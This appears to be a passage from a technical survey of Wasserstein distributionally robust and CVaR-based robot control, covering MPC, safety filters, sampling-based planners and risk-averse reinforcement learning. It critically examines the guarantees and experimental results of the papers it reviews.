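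In *Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance* (Kim and Yang, 2021), the adversary has its own policy and is penalised for departing from the data. This does change the robot's feedback rule, which has a closed form and is related to H-infinity control, a classical method that limits how strongly disturbances can affect a system. However, a quadratic cost cannot describe an obstacle, so none of these results limits the risk of collision.

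MPC can include constraints, but a guarantee for each plan does not automatically hold for a robot that keeps replanning. McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, prove guarantees for the replanning robot when the dynamics are linear, the constraints convex and the costs quadratic. They also show that, with a common choice for the cost beyond the planning horizon, long-term performance is exactly the same for every ambiguity set, so robust MPC has no long-term performance advantage over MPC that uses the estimated distribution directly.

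This fits the LQG results, since an MPC controller with this cost behaves like the standard linear rule when no constraint affects its plan. But a delivery robot that keeps meeting pedestrians has non-convex constraints that affect its plan all the time, so robustness could still improve its performance.

### A radius from an adaptive controller

The distribution of a robot's state changes at every step, and the controller sees only one draw from each distribution. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering*, Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues (2025) point out that this makes finite-sample bounds unusable. They add a second controller that keeps the real robot close to the model, with a proven limit on the remaining gap.

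This second controller uses L1 adaptive control. A predictor runs the known model alongside the robot and regularly compares its prediction with the measured state. The difference gives an estimate of the forces missing from the model. A low-pass filter smooths the estimate, and the controller subtracts the smoothed estimate from the planned action. If a drone drifts left faster than the model predicts, the controller adds thrust to the right.

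*L1-DRAC* (2025) extends the method to systems with random disturbances and bounds the Wasserstein distance between the true and nominal state distributions. It cites earlier uses of L1 control on a subscale NASA aircraft, a Learjet and drones, but these uses are evidence for the controller, not the new bound.

The bound needs no samples, so it has no data confidence level. It holds with certainty if its assumptions do, and in the version that Gahlawat and colleagues use, they are demanding:

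- The unknown forces act through the same channels as the robot's actuators, so that the controller can cancel them. A sideways gust on a car breaks this assumption, because the engine and brakes cannot push sideways.
- The unknown forces and the unknown part of the noise have known Lipschitz constants and known limits on how fast they grow with the state.
- The known part of the dynamics is linear and stable, if necessary after feedback.
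- The nominal state has a known bound on its typical size, and the adaptive controller is fast enough.

Known constants thus replace samples. Like the diameter of a support, these constants can be estimated from data but not proved. The radius also includes two allowances for the known noise, and these allowances do not shrink as the controller gets faster, so the theorem would give a positive radius even with a perfect model, when the true distance could be zero.

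Gahlawat and colleagues put this radius into the Lipschitz formula for p = 2 but report no experiments. Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, add moving obstacles. An adaptive controller cannot make an obstacle follow its forecast, so the radius for the obstacles still comes from independent samples. The planner adds the two radii and limits the worst-case probability of collision to 5%. The guarantee assumes that obstacles do not react to the robot, and it holds only at the planning instants, not between them. It also lapses whenever the planner finds no acceptable plan, which the method does not rule out.

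The simulations used four reference paths with 100 runs each. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, a failure to find an acceptable plan, or a numerical breakdown.

| Path | Model exact | Model wrong, no adaptation | Model wrong, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Circle | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Lissajous curve | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Spiral | 2% | 44% | 1% |

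Adaptation almost removes the effect of the wrong model. The results are weaker evidence for the certified radius, because Hakobyan and colleagues started from the theoretical bound and then tuned the radius to balance caution and performance. The planner also estimated CVaR at α = 0.95 from 40 samples, so only two samples were in the tail.

*Distributionally Robust Adaptive Iterative Covariance Steering for Small-Body Proximity Operations* (Khatana, Gahlawat and colleagues, 2026) simulates a spacecraft flying around an asteroid with large errors in the modelled gravity. In 1,000 pairs of trials, adaptation reduced entries into a keep-out zone from 327 to 2 and collisions from 164 to none. The trials with and without adaptation used the same planned policy, so they measure the benefit of adaptation, not of the Wasserstein ball.

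The printed numbers also raise doubts about the ball. Its radius is 0.128 asteroid radii. With at most 1% of the probability in the tail, the Lipschitz formula gives a margin of at least 1.28 asteroid radii. The manoeuvre has to end only 0.075 outside the keep-out zone, so no plan can satisfy the printed constraint at the endpoint.

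## Planners and safety filters that use worst-case CVaR

A robot can use worst-case CVaR only if it finishes the calculation before its next action is due. Researchers have built this criterion, or a closely related one, into controllers that optimise a single plan, filters that check another controller's plan, and planners that score thousands of random plans.

### Constraints in model predictive control

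*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Collision Avoidance Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Hakobyan and Yang, 2020) makes worst-case CVaR a constraint in MPC. The controller takes a reference path, a model of the robot, the current shape of each obstacle, and samples of how far each obstacle may have moved by each future step. The engineer chooses the CVaR level α, the Wasserstein radius ε and a risk limit. At every time step, the controller looks for the plan that stays close to the reference path with little control effort and keeps the worst-case CVaR within the limit for every obstacle at every future step.

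The loss is the robot's depth inside an obstacle, or zero if it is outside. Each obstacle is a convex shape with flat faces, so the depth is the distance to the nearest face. Duality turns the worst case into a finite problem in which every sample has its own weights on the obstacle's faces. With ten samples, two obstacles and a horizon of 20 steps, there are 400 sets of weights. The constraints multiply these weights by the robot's position, which makes the problem non-convex.

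Hakobyan and Yang tried an interior-point solver, which finds a local optimum, and a branch-and-bound method, which can find the global optimum to within a set tolerance if the robot has linear dynamics. The branch-and-bound method replaces each product of weight and position with linear bounds, which gives a lower limit on the objective value of any plan in a region of the search space. It repeatedly splits the regions and discards those whose lower limit is higher than the objective value of the best plan so far.

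They simulated a car and a drone, with ten samples per step and α = 0.95. The computing times below are the total for a run divided by the number of steps. This assumes that the drone's published times are also totals.

| Robot and solver | Radius (m) | Computing time per step | Control interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, local | 0.0005 | 1.4 s | 0.05 s | 642 |
| Car, local | 0.002 | 2.8 s | 0.05 s | 943 |
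| Drone, local | 0.001 | 1.0 s | 0.1 s | 14.0 |
| Drone, local | 0.003 | 2.7 s | 0.1 s | 86.3 |
| Drone, global | 0.001 | 18 s | 0.1 s | 13.5 |
| Drone, global | 0.003 | 199 s | 0.1 s | 80.3 |

Even the fastest of these runs took about ten times too long for real-time control. The global solver reduced the cost by only 4–7%. A controller that used the ten samples without a Wasserstein ball violated its safety constraint in both scenes, while the robust controller avoided every obstacle.

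Hakobyan and Yang also measured how reliably the car kept its true CVaR within the limit of 0.02 m. With ten samples, the reliability at the worst time step was 49% for a radius of 0.001 m and 100% for 0.00125 m. They chose these radii by experiment, and a computed radius would be far larger. Because the obstacles in this test move within a square 0.4 m wide, the allowance for an unlucky dataset alone would be 0.22 m with ten samples and a data confidence of 95%.

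The 100% is probably partly due to the scene. A radius of 0.00125 m adds 0.025 m to the CVaR, but the limit allows a CVaR of 0.02 m, so the robot may pass 5 mm from the closest sampled position of the obstacle. If the robot passes at exactly this distance and the obstacle moves directly towards or away from it, the true CVaR is within the limit for only about 60% of datasets, so the car must usually have stayed farther away than the limit required.

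### Repeated trips and smaller problems

The exact problem grows with every new sample, which is awkward for a robot that keeps collecting data. In *Wasserstein distributionally robust risk-constrained iterative MPC for motion planning*, Zolanvari and Cherukuri (2023) consider a robot that repeats the same trip past a randomly moving obstacle. Each trip adds samples of the obstacle's position and a record of the states the robot passed through. On later trips, every short plan must end in one of these recorded states, from which the robot has a known path to the goal. If new data make part of an old trajectory look unsafe, the robot deletes that trajectory from the record. The method needs an initial trajectory that is safe wherever the obstacle may be.

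Their first way to shrink the problem is to replace the samples with a few cluster centres and enlarge the ball by the greatest distance between a sample and its centre. The larger radius preserves the guarantee, as it does when Gracia and colleagues merge samples, but it can make the solution much more conservative.

In the simulation, the tail is 5% and the obstacle's position varies within a square 0.9 m wide. No two positions are more than 1.27 m apart, so a radius of 0.05 × 1.27 = 0.064 m is enough for an adversary to move the entire tail to the most harmful position. With only five clusters, some sample is almost certain to be further than that from its centre. The worst-case CVaR then equals the worst possible loss, and the planner is doing classical robust control. This fits with the clustered version staying close to its cautious starting path.

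Like Hakobyan and Yang's risk map, the alternative moves work out of the control loop. It computes a safe region before each trip. For each face of the obstacle, the robot computes the worst-case CVaR of how far the obstacle moves in that face's direction, then shifts the face outwards by that amount plus the required clearance. A square obstacle becomes a larger rectangle, and the planner only has to keep the robot outside it. The size of the planning problem no longer depends on the number of samples.

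Over 20 trips, both methods cut the computing time, and their advantage grew as samples accumulated. The safe-region method was slightly faster at each step and also gave paths with lower objective values, because it removed the products of weights and positions from the problem being solved. The simulation began with 15 samples and a radius of 0.001 m, which is far too small for the guarantee to apply.

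### Filters that check a plan

A safety filter leaves most of the planning to another controller. One design uses sampled predictions of each obstacle's path to compute half-spaces in which the robot is safe, then solves an MPC-like problem to correct the proposed plan. If the engineer fixes the direction of each dividing plane in advance, the loss is linear in the obstacle's position. The Lipschitz formula then gives the exact worst-case CVaR, provided that the obstacle's position is unrestricted. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the filter only has to solve a convex quadratic program. However, fixing the directions restricts the robot to one side of each obstacle.

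Barrier functions require even less prediction because they constrain only the next step. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a distributionally robust version by Long, Yi and co-authors that handles perception errors. This version requires dynamics that are affine in both the action and the noise.

Cherenson and colleagues propose a filter that avoids this restriction. The robot has a fast controller without safety guarantees and a backup policy that can bring it to a safe set and keep it there with a known probability. For a car, the backup might be to slow down and circle. The filter only has to decide how long the fast controller may continue:

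1. It considers up to 50 possible switching times. For each one, it simulates hundreds of runs in which the robot uses the fast controller until that time and the backup afterwards.
2. It counts the runs whose smallest safety margin is at most Kε, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin with respect to the noise.
3. It converts the count into an upper bound on the probability of failure, with a correction for testing many switching times at once.
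4. It picks the latest switching time whose bound is acceptable. If there is none, it keeps the last approved time.

The Wasserstein ball uses p = ∞, so each simulated noise sequence can shift by at most ε, which changes the margin by at most Kε. The filter limits the worst-case probability of failure instead of the CVaR. However, its limit covers the robot's entire future under the approved plan, while the MPC constraint covers each step separately.

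The guarantee assumes that the engineer knows K and ε. When ε is unknown, Cherenson and colleagues suggest treating it as a tuning parameter. In their tests on a simple car model, the assumption holds by construction because they created the estimated noise by shifting each true noise sample by a distance of ε.

| Simulation | Runs | Comparison controller: safe runs | New filter: safe runs | Computing time |
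|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 25 | 16% (older backup filter) | 96% | 20 ms |
| Racing car, known Gaussian noise | 50 | 92% (no filter) | 94% | 21 ms |
| Racing car, noise from recorded laps | 50 | 76% (no filter) | 92% | 21 ms |
| F-16 in a canyon | 50 | 40% (no filter) | 88% | 12 ms |

The filter reduced the racing car's average speed by less than 2% and the jet's by 3%. It helped most when the noise estimate was wrong. With the correct Gaussian noise, the results differed by a single run.

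On the simple car, the barrier-function filter needed 26 ms per step and was safe in 16% of runs. A Wasserstein MPC method with a linearised model needed 7.3 s and was safe in 28%. Both percentages count every solver failure as unsafe, so they don't give collision rates. Cherenson and colleagues also cite Hakobyan and Yang's MPC paper as showing that such planners can need hundreds of seconds per time step. That is roughly right for the global solver on the drone, but the local solver took one to three seconds.

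The researchers had no verified backup policies for the racing car and the jet, so they designed them by hand. With these policies, the guarantee covers only the simulated horizon, which is 0.5 s for the racing car. The car's backup policy drives at 6 m/s, and braking to that speed from 52 m/s takes about 2.6 s at the model's limit of 18 m/s². A plan can therefore pass the check even if the car would leave the track later while braking.

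The guarantee also applies to each decision separately. A run of 7.5 s contains about 150 decisions, so limiting the failure probability of each one only weakly limits that of the whole run. When Cherenson and colleagues allowed a 10% failure probability per decision, the simple car was safe in 80% of runs. At 5%, it was safe in 88% of one set of 25 runs and 92% of another with the same settings.

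At a limit of 1%, the filter always used the backup policy and the car never reached its goal, because there were too few simulated runs. The researchers reserved half of the 1% for failures of the backup policy, which left about 0.5% for the simulated part. With 1,000 runs for each of 50 switching times and a data confidence of 99%, the upper bound would be 0.85% even if no run failed, so no switching time could pass. About 1,700 runs per switching time would have been needed.

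### Sampling-based control

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) plans by sampling, so it needs no solver. It randomly changes the current plan to create many candidates and simulates each one. The new plan is a weighted average of the candidates, with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises. A graphics processor can simulate the candidates in parallel, and neither the dynamics nor the cost has to be convex.

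Risk-aware MPPI, an earlier method, adds a penalty to the cost of a candidate plan if its CVaR is too high. DR²-MPPI, by Beklaryan and colleagues, replaces the CVaR with the Lipschitz bound on its worst case. It takes ten predicted positions of each obstacle at each step, computes the CVaR, adds ε/(1−α), and penalises any positive result for the most dangerous obstacle. The penalty is a soft constraint, so the robot can still choose a plan that exceeds the limit if the alternatives have high enough costs.

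In their first simulation, a vehicle 0.8 m long crosses a roundabout among vehicles that follow recorded paths. The planner receives new predictions only every 0.4 s and reuses the old ones in between. In the second, a small drone flies a figure of eight among two other drones. For each simulation, Beklaryan and colleagues tried a range of radii in preliminary runs, picked one that balanced safety and cost, and kept it fixed for 100 new runs per controller. They chose a radius of 0.094 m for the vehicle, with a margin of 1.88 m, and a radius of 0.0015 m for the drone, with a margin of 0.03 m.

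| Controller | Vehicle: runs with a collision | Vehicle: cost | Drone: runs with a collision | Drone: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI without a risk term | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| MPPI with estimated collision probabilities | 24 | 6.07 | 95 | 1,190 |
| Risk-aware MPPI, no margin | 52 | 6.66 | 47 | 1,301 |
| Risk-aware MPPI, same margin set by hand | 0 | 9.95 | 2 | 2,044 |
| DR²-MPPI, radius zero | 67 | 6.81 | 37 | 1,410 |
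| DR²-MPPI, chosen radius | 0 | 7.29 | 1 | 1,721 |

The costs cover only runs without a collision. DR²-MPPI took 19 ms per update for the vehicle and 12 ms for the drone, within their control intervals of 40 ms and 20 ms. The method that estimates collision probabilities took 65 ms for the vehicle, which is too slow for real-time use.

The four CVaR controllers form an ablation, a test that changes one part of a method at a time. DR²-MPPI differs from the older controller in its margin and in how it adds up and penalises risk along a plan. Without a margin, the vehicle collided in more runs with the new penalty than with the old one (67 against 52), but the drone collided in fewer (37 against 47), so the new penalty has no consistent safety benefit. Adding the radius to the new controller cut the number of runs with collisions from 67 to none for the vehicle and from 37 to one for the drone.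 Giving the older controller an equal margin worked about as well.

The margin therefore prevented the collisions, whatever its source. The new penalty lowered the cost by 27% for the vehicle and 16% for the drone, compared with the older controller at the same margin. However, the vehicle's closest approach to another vehicle averaged 0.77 m with DR²-MPPI and 1.98 m with the older controller, even though both had a margin of 1.88 m. The new controller apparently lets the vehicle enter the margin more readily when staying outside it would add a lot to the cost. This may be sensible driving, but it also means that the robot often exceeds the worst-case CVaR limit from which the margin was derived.

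The margin may also be large because the predictions were stale. At 2.8 m/s, the robot's reference speed, a vehicle travels 1.1 m between updates. More frequent predictions might have allowed a much smaller radius.

Beklaryan and colleagues then flew two real drones in opposite directions around the same figure of eight, with four encounters per run and five runs per setting. DR²-MPPI used a radius of 0.0085 m, nearly six times the one used in simulation, which gives a margin of 0.17 m around drones modelled as spheres 0.08 m wide. It had no collisions, and its closest approach averaged 0.077 m. When the radius was set to zero, it collided in three of the five runs. Risk-aware MPPI without a margin collided in four of five runs with either 10 or 50 predicted positions, so extra samples from the same predictor did not help.

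The real drones faced errors that the predictor did not model, such as downwash when one flew above the other. The experiment shows that the controller can run on real hardware and that a margin helps there too. But the researchers did not fly the older controller with an equal margin, so the flights cannot show whether DR²-MPPI is better than the older controller with a margin set by hand. Beklaryan and colleagues state that they chose the radii empirically and that their results are not a safety guarantee.

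### What a run without collisions proves

Suppose a robot has a probability q of colliding in each run, and the runs are independent. It completes N runs without a collision with probability (1−q)^N. The largest q for which this probability is still at least 5% is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

This is the upper limit on the collision rate at 95% confidence, and it is about 3/N when N is large. If some runs fail, the binomial distribution gives a similar limit. Cherenson and colleagues use the same kind of bound inside their filter. Here are the limits for the tests above.

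| Test | Failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| DR²-MPPI, simulated vehicle | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| DR²-MPPI, simulated drone | 1 of 100 | 4.7% |
| DR²-MPPI, real drones | 0 of 5 | 45% |
| Backup filter, simple car | 1 of 25 | 18% |
| Backup filter, racing car with recorded noise | 4 of 50 | 17% |
| Backup filter, F-16 | 6 of 50 | 22% |

If the four encounters in each real flight were independent, the five flights would count as 20 trials, and the limit per encounter would be 14%. The comparison with radius zero is also weak. All three collisions in the ten flights across both settings happened at radius zero, but this would occur by chance one time in 12 even if the radius made no difference.

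Engineers would need about 3,000 runs without a collision to show with the same confidence that a robot collides in fewer than one run in a thousand. Even then, the result would hold only for runs like those in the test. The 100 vehicle runs all used one roundabout, so the 3% figure does not apply to other junctions or other drivers.

Collision counts also leave out severity. Test runs can bound the CVaR as well, without any model of the robot, if the engineer knows the largest possible loss M. With 95% confidence, at most a share q of future runs will be worse than the worst run so far, where q comes from the formula above. At α = 0.95, if q is below 0.05, those runs fill at most a share q/0.05 of the tail, and the rest of the tail is no worse than the worst run. So

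CVaR ≤ (q/0.05) × M + (1 − q/0.05) × worst loss so far

If two round robots can overlap by at most 0.50 m, and their closest pass in 100 runs left 0.10 m of clearance, then q is 2.95% and the bound on the CVaR is 0.59 × 0.50 − 0.41 × 0.10, or about +0.25 m. So 100 runs without a collision are not enough to rule out an average overlap of 0.25 m in the worst 5% of runs. The bound falls to zero after about 360 runs if the clearance never drops below 0.10 m.

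## Training robot policies with CVaR and Wasserstein robustness

The planners and filters in the previous section apply their risk criterion every time the robot acts, whereas reinforcement learning usually applies one only during training. A robot, nearly always simulated, attempts a task many times, and after each batch of attempts an algorithm adjusts the policy to make good outcomes more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. Its return is the sum of the rewards received during the episode, and its loss is the negative of the return.

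The finished policy is a neural network that turns observations into actions. Running the network takes far less computation than solving an optimisation problem. But the network doesn't calculate a CVaR before choosing an action, so no risk limit stops the robot if it meets a situation that was missing from training.

### CVaR policy gradients

The training algorithm follows a policy gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that reduces the loss fastest. Rockafellar and Uryasev's convex methods don't apply, because the policy affects the distribution of outcomes. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient for this case:

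gradient of CVaR = average over the worst 1−α of episodes of (L − VaR) × gradient of log p(episode)

Here p(episode) is the probability of the episode under the current policy. Computing the last factor requires no model of the environment, because the policy's parameters affect only the probabilities of the robot's actions.

The VaR appears because it is the minimising threshold in the formula for CVaR. A small shift in that threshold makes no difference, so the gradient only has to account for changes in the episodes' probabilities. Applying an ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes is simpler, but it omits the VaR term, and Tamar and colleagues show that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large, even with unlimited data. The bias of their own estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N for N episodes. They prove that training converges to a local optimum, which may be much worse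 than the best policy. They tested the method on Tetris.

### Learning only from failures

With 400 episodes per update and α = 0.95, this method uses 20 episodes and discards 380. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the discarded episodes include all the successes, and they call the result "blindness to success".

They demonstrate it in a simulated maze. The agent gets 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes away a random number of points, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The loss to the guard averages 6.4 points over all crossings, but about 76 points over the worst 5%. The short route therefore has a better average return than the long route but a worse CVaR.

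The standard CVaR method never settled on the long route. Up to half of the episodes in a batch took it, but none of those was among the worst 5%. In most updates, every episode in the worst 5% reached neither the guard nor the target and scored exactly −32. These scores all equalled the VaR, so the gradient was zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove that such ties can stall training. If the worst quarter of outcomes are tied, with 400 episodes per update and α = 0.95, the probability that training escapes the stall within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the sampled tail then almost never extends beyond the tied outcomes.

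Their remedy combines a rising confidence level with a sampler that picks harder conditions, such as more frequent guards and higher charges. The confidence level starts at zero, so that every episode counts, and rises to its target over the first 80% of training. The algorithm gives the harder episodes less weight to correct for how often the sampler picks them. In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when both were used. With the rising confidence level alone, it learned the short route, and with the sampler alone, it stayed stuck.

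In a driving simulation, a car had to follow an erratic leader. The combined method cut the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.99 by 28% and avoided the rare accidents that occurred with a policy trained on the average cost. The standard CVaR method did worse than that policy even on CVaR. The combined method requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but much harder on a road.

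Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, object that a policy first trained to optimise the average return can get stuck at the solution that is best on average. They keep every episode but treat any return above a cap as equal to the cap. If L is the loss and z is the cap expressed as a loss, they minimise the average of max(L, z), which equals z + E[(L − z)+]. For a fixed z, this is the inner problem in Bäuerle and Ott's method, so solving it gives the lowest CVaR if z is the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy.

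Nobody knows that VaR in advance, so Mead and colleagues let the cap follow the current policy's VaR, but never let it fall below a level slightly better than the return from doing nothing. In the maze, this minimum would be just above −32. Failed episodes would then score worse than successful ones, and the gradient would not vanish. But if the cap is too high, the policy will be less cautious than the engineer intended.

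### Learned return distributions

Many training methods use a second network, called a critic, to predict the return from each state and action. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the whole distribution of the return, often as a list of quantiles. Zhu and colleagues explain that a common way to train the critic is to reduce the Wasserstein distance between its prediction and a target built from the next reward and the next prediction. Reducing this distance fits the critic to the training data but does not protect against errors in the simulator.

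With 20 equally spaced quantiles for each action, a robot can compare actions by their CVaR at α = 0.90, which is the average of the worst two quantiles. However, *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which choosing the action with the lowest CVaR at each step minimises neither the CVaR of the whole run nor the nested CVaR. For the whole run, this rule fails because it ignores the losses so far.

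The spread of the predicted return can also serve as a warning. In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023), a four-legged robot switches policies according to the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of its predicted return. This gap measures only aleatoric uncertainty, so it may stay small on unfamiliar terrain.

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) estimate the tail directly from episodes. They maximise the average return subject to a limit on its CVaR, and train several policies with different confidence levels. Training one policy took about 15 minutes, with 2,048 simulated robots walking on flat ground. Under disturbances, the policies had nearly twice the mean and tail returns of a standard policy. On a real Unitree Go2 robot, a selection algorithm tries the policies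 in turn and finds the best one for unknown terrain within two minutes.

The CVaR limit in this study follows a moving average of the policy's own VaR rather than a fixed safety requirement. Because VaR is never worse than CVaR, the limit keeps pushing the policy to improve its tail. The selection algorithm then searches for the level of caution that gives the highest average return, so that choice is itself risk-neutral. The robot also has to try policies that may make it fall.

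### A ball around each transition

A Markov decision process describes a task by a set of states, a set of actions, and a distribution of the next state for each state and action. The Wasserstein-robust version puts a ball around each of these distributions. With V(s) as the lowest worst-case loss from state s to the end of the run,

V(s) = min over actions of max over distributions in the ball of { loss now + E[V(next state)] }

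Zhu and colleagues credit Yang's 2017 work with reducing the inner maximum to a finite convex program when the nominal distribution has finitely many outcomes.

The equation assumes that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. This lets the planner solve one step at a time, but it can make the robot too cautious. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor and back. Each leg uses 10% of its battery if the floor is level, and an unknown slope may add or save 2 percentage points. A real slope that adds 2 points on the way out saves 2 on the way back, so the round trip always uses 20%. The adversary can make the corridor uphill in both directions, for a total of 24%. A robot with 22% charge would therefore not attempt a trip that is certain to succeed. Nested CVaR can be too cautious for the same reason.

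Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning, one of the methods in the survey, gives the adversary a single budget that limits the average squared Wasserstein distance from the nominal transitions, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action. The adversary changes the transitions through the parameters of a shared model. If one of those parameters is the slope, a corridor that is uphill in one direction must be downhill in the other. However, averaging the distance allows large errors in rare situations. In a state that accounts for 1% of visits, the transition can be ten times as far from the nominal one as it could be if the same budget were spread evenly.

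Alptürk and Renganathan (2022), in *Path Planning Using Wassertein Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, applied the idea to a neural network that estimates the value of each action, replacing the inner maximum with the Lipschitz bound. In simulation, a point robot subject to random disturbances moved past two round obstacles to a goal. The collision rate was 6.6% with standard training, 3.1% with the new method at radius zero, and 2.4% at a radius of 0.067.

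Most of the improvement therefore came without a Wasserstein ball. The new method averages over 10,000 recorded disturbances at each update, while the standard one uses a single observed outcome. As in planning, the Lipschitz correction is the same for every action, so the ball can't change which action looks best at a given step. Over a run, the correction acts much like a fixed penalty per step. The remaining difference of 0.7 percentage points may be due to chance in training, since the study apparently compares one trained network per setting. The ball's radius is also not certified, because its formula leaves out the average distance between the samples and the true distribution.

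### Randomising the simulator

Engineers usually prepare a policy for real hardware through domain randomisation, in which they train it in a simulator and vary the friction, masses, motor strength and sensor noise between episodes. Zeng and Dixit note that choosing the ranges for these parameters takes a lot of manual work.

In the corridor, randomisation would draw one slope per episode, so the policy would learn that a round trip uses 20% of the battery. This avoids the excess caution that comes from assuming a separate adversary in each state. But standard randomisation minimises the average loss, so a policy can do badly on the few slippery floors if it does well on the rest. EPOpt, a 2016 method described in *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), instead uses CVaR over an ensemble of simulated models. CVaR only reweights the simulated variants, so it doesn't prepare the policy for a floor more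 slippery than any of them. A Wasserstein ball could include such a floor.

Queeney and Benosman extended the link between risk aversion and robustness in 2023. They put a probability distribution over transition models and applied a coherent risk measure, such as CVaR, across the models at each step, for both the task reward and the safety cost. They showed that this is equivalent to a distributionally robust safe-learning problem, so engineers can get robustness without training an adversary. Their ambiguity set also consists of reweighted models, so it has the same limitation.

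### A CVaR limit with checks after training

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal among eight cylinders. Each step within 0.5 m of an obstacle adds one to the cost, and the episode ends as a collision if the distance falls below 0.4 m. The method maximises the return while limiting the CVaR of the total cost to 10 at α = 0.9. A distributional critic predicts the cost, and the policy takes the remaining cost budget as an input.

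After training, a verification tool called POLAR computes bounds on the actions the network could output if each input were wrong by up to 0.01. The researchers take nine actions within these bounds and simulate each for one control interval. They count a state as safe if none of the nine leads to a collision.

| What the method limits | Success | Collisions | Average cost | States counted as safe |
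|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (TD3) | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| Average cost (RCPO) | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| CVaR, assuming a Gaussian (WCSAC) | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR, learned quantiles (CVaR-CPO) | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| CVaR, new method | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

The new method did best, but CVaR can't be the only reason, since the two older CVaR methods had more collisions than the method that limits the average cost. Raising only the confidence level, from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9, cut collisions from 12% to 1.7%, which is better evidence that CVaR helps. The cost is also a poor measure of collisions, because a robot that drove straight into an obstacle might spend only a few steps in the danger zone and stay well within the limit of 10.

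He and colleagues then ran 500 trials on a real Clearpath Jackal robot in a matching laboratory layout. The collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0% and the success rate fell to 90.0%, while the share of states counted as safe barely changed, at 99.2%. The check covers only the next control interval and uses an idealised model of the robot's motion, so it can miss the effects of motor delays. Even in real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of the states counted as safe. He and colleagues state that the check does not formally prove that the whole control loop is safe.

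### Learned risk levels in a barrier layer

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the risk criterion in the robot's control loop. Its network outputs an action, a risk level for each nearby obstacle and an extra safety margin. A final layer solves a small quadratic program to find the action closest to the network's that meets a CVaR barrier condition. Because the training algorithm can differentiate through this layer, the network learns to produce outputs that work well after the correction.

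In the model, each obstacle may continue forward or swerve to either side, with Gaussian noise around each option. The layer requires the CVaR condition to hold for each option separately, which keeps the constraints linear in the action. In simulation, the robot crossed a space with 20 moving obstacles. An ablation with 500 episodes per version measured the contribution of each part.

| Risk level | Extra margin | Success | Collisions |
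|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 97.0% | 2.6% |
| Fixed | Learned | 92.0% | 7.6% |
| Learned | Fixed | 85.4% | 14.0% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 84.8% | 14.4% |
| No barrier layer | – | 80.4% | 19.6% |

The learned margin matters most. Learning it alone improves success by 7.2 percentage points, while learning only the risk level improves it by 0.6 points, which is within chance variation. The effect on speed is unclear because the paper gives the full system's average trip time as 6.9 s in one table and 14.4 s in another. Without the barrier layer, trips took a little over 6 s.

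The paper proves a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for a whole run, but with the experiment's settings that bound is close to zero. The tail shares for the obstacles add up to 0.5 at each step. With Gaussian noise, this allows the barrier condition to fail with a probability of about 20% per step. Over the 69 steps of a 6.9-second trip, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 0.8⁶⁹, or two in ten million. Under the paper's simpler bound, a 95% guarantee would require the shares to add up to about 0.0007.

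The simulator also gave the layer the true parameters of the obstacles' noise, and the layer accounted for only the three nearest obstacles. If no action meets the condition, the program relaxes the condition.

### Guarantees after training and on hardware

Guarantees about the training process are of little use for predicting how safe the finished network is. A proof that training converges to a local optimum does not bound the CVaR at that optimum. Training treats a CVaR constraint as a penalty whose weight the algorithm keeps adjusting, so the final policy may still violate the constraint. The worst-case Bellman equation for a Markov decision process gives a valid bound only if its solution is accurate in every state the robot could reach. A neural network only approximates that solution, and an error of e at each step can add up to Te over T steps.

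Checks on the finished network avoid this problem. POLAR's bounds on the network's actions hold however the network was trained, and they also hold on hardware if sensor errors stay within the assumed limit. A barrier layer can correct a bad proposal from any network, so its one-step guarantee also holds regardless of training, provided the obstacle model is right and the layer never relaxes the barrier condition. On a real robot, a learned predictor would have to supply that model, which would reintroduce the forecast errors that a Wasserstein ball is meant to cover.

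Engineers can also treat the finished policy as a single fixed plan and test it on new simulated episodes. The finite-sample bound for a fixed plan then applies, whatever the size of the network. This bound needed 553,000 samples for an allowance of 0.1 m. Collecting that many on a real robot would be impractical, but a simulator that runs 2,048 robots at once, like Zeng and Dixit's, can produce them in about 270 batches.

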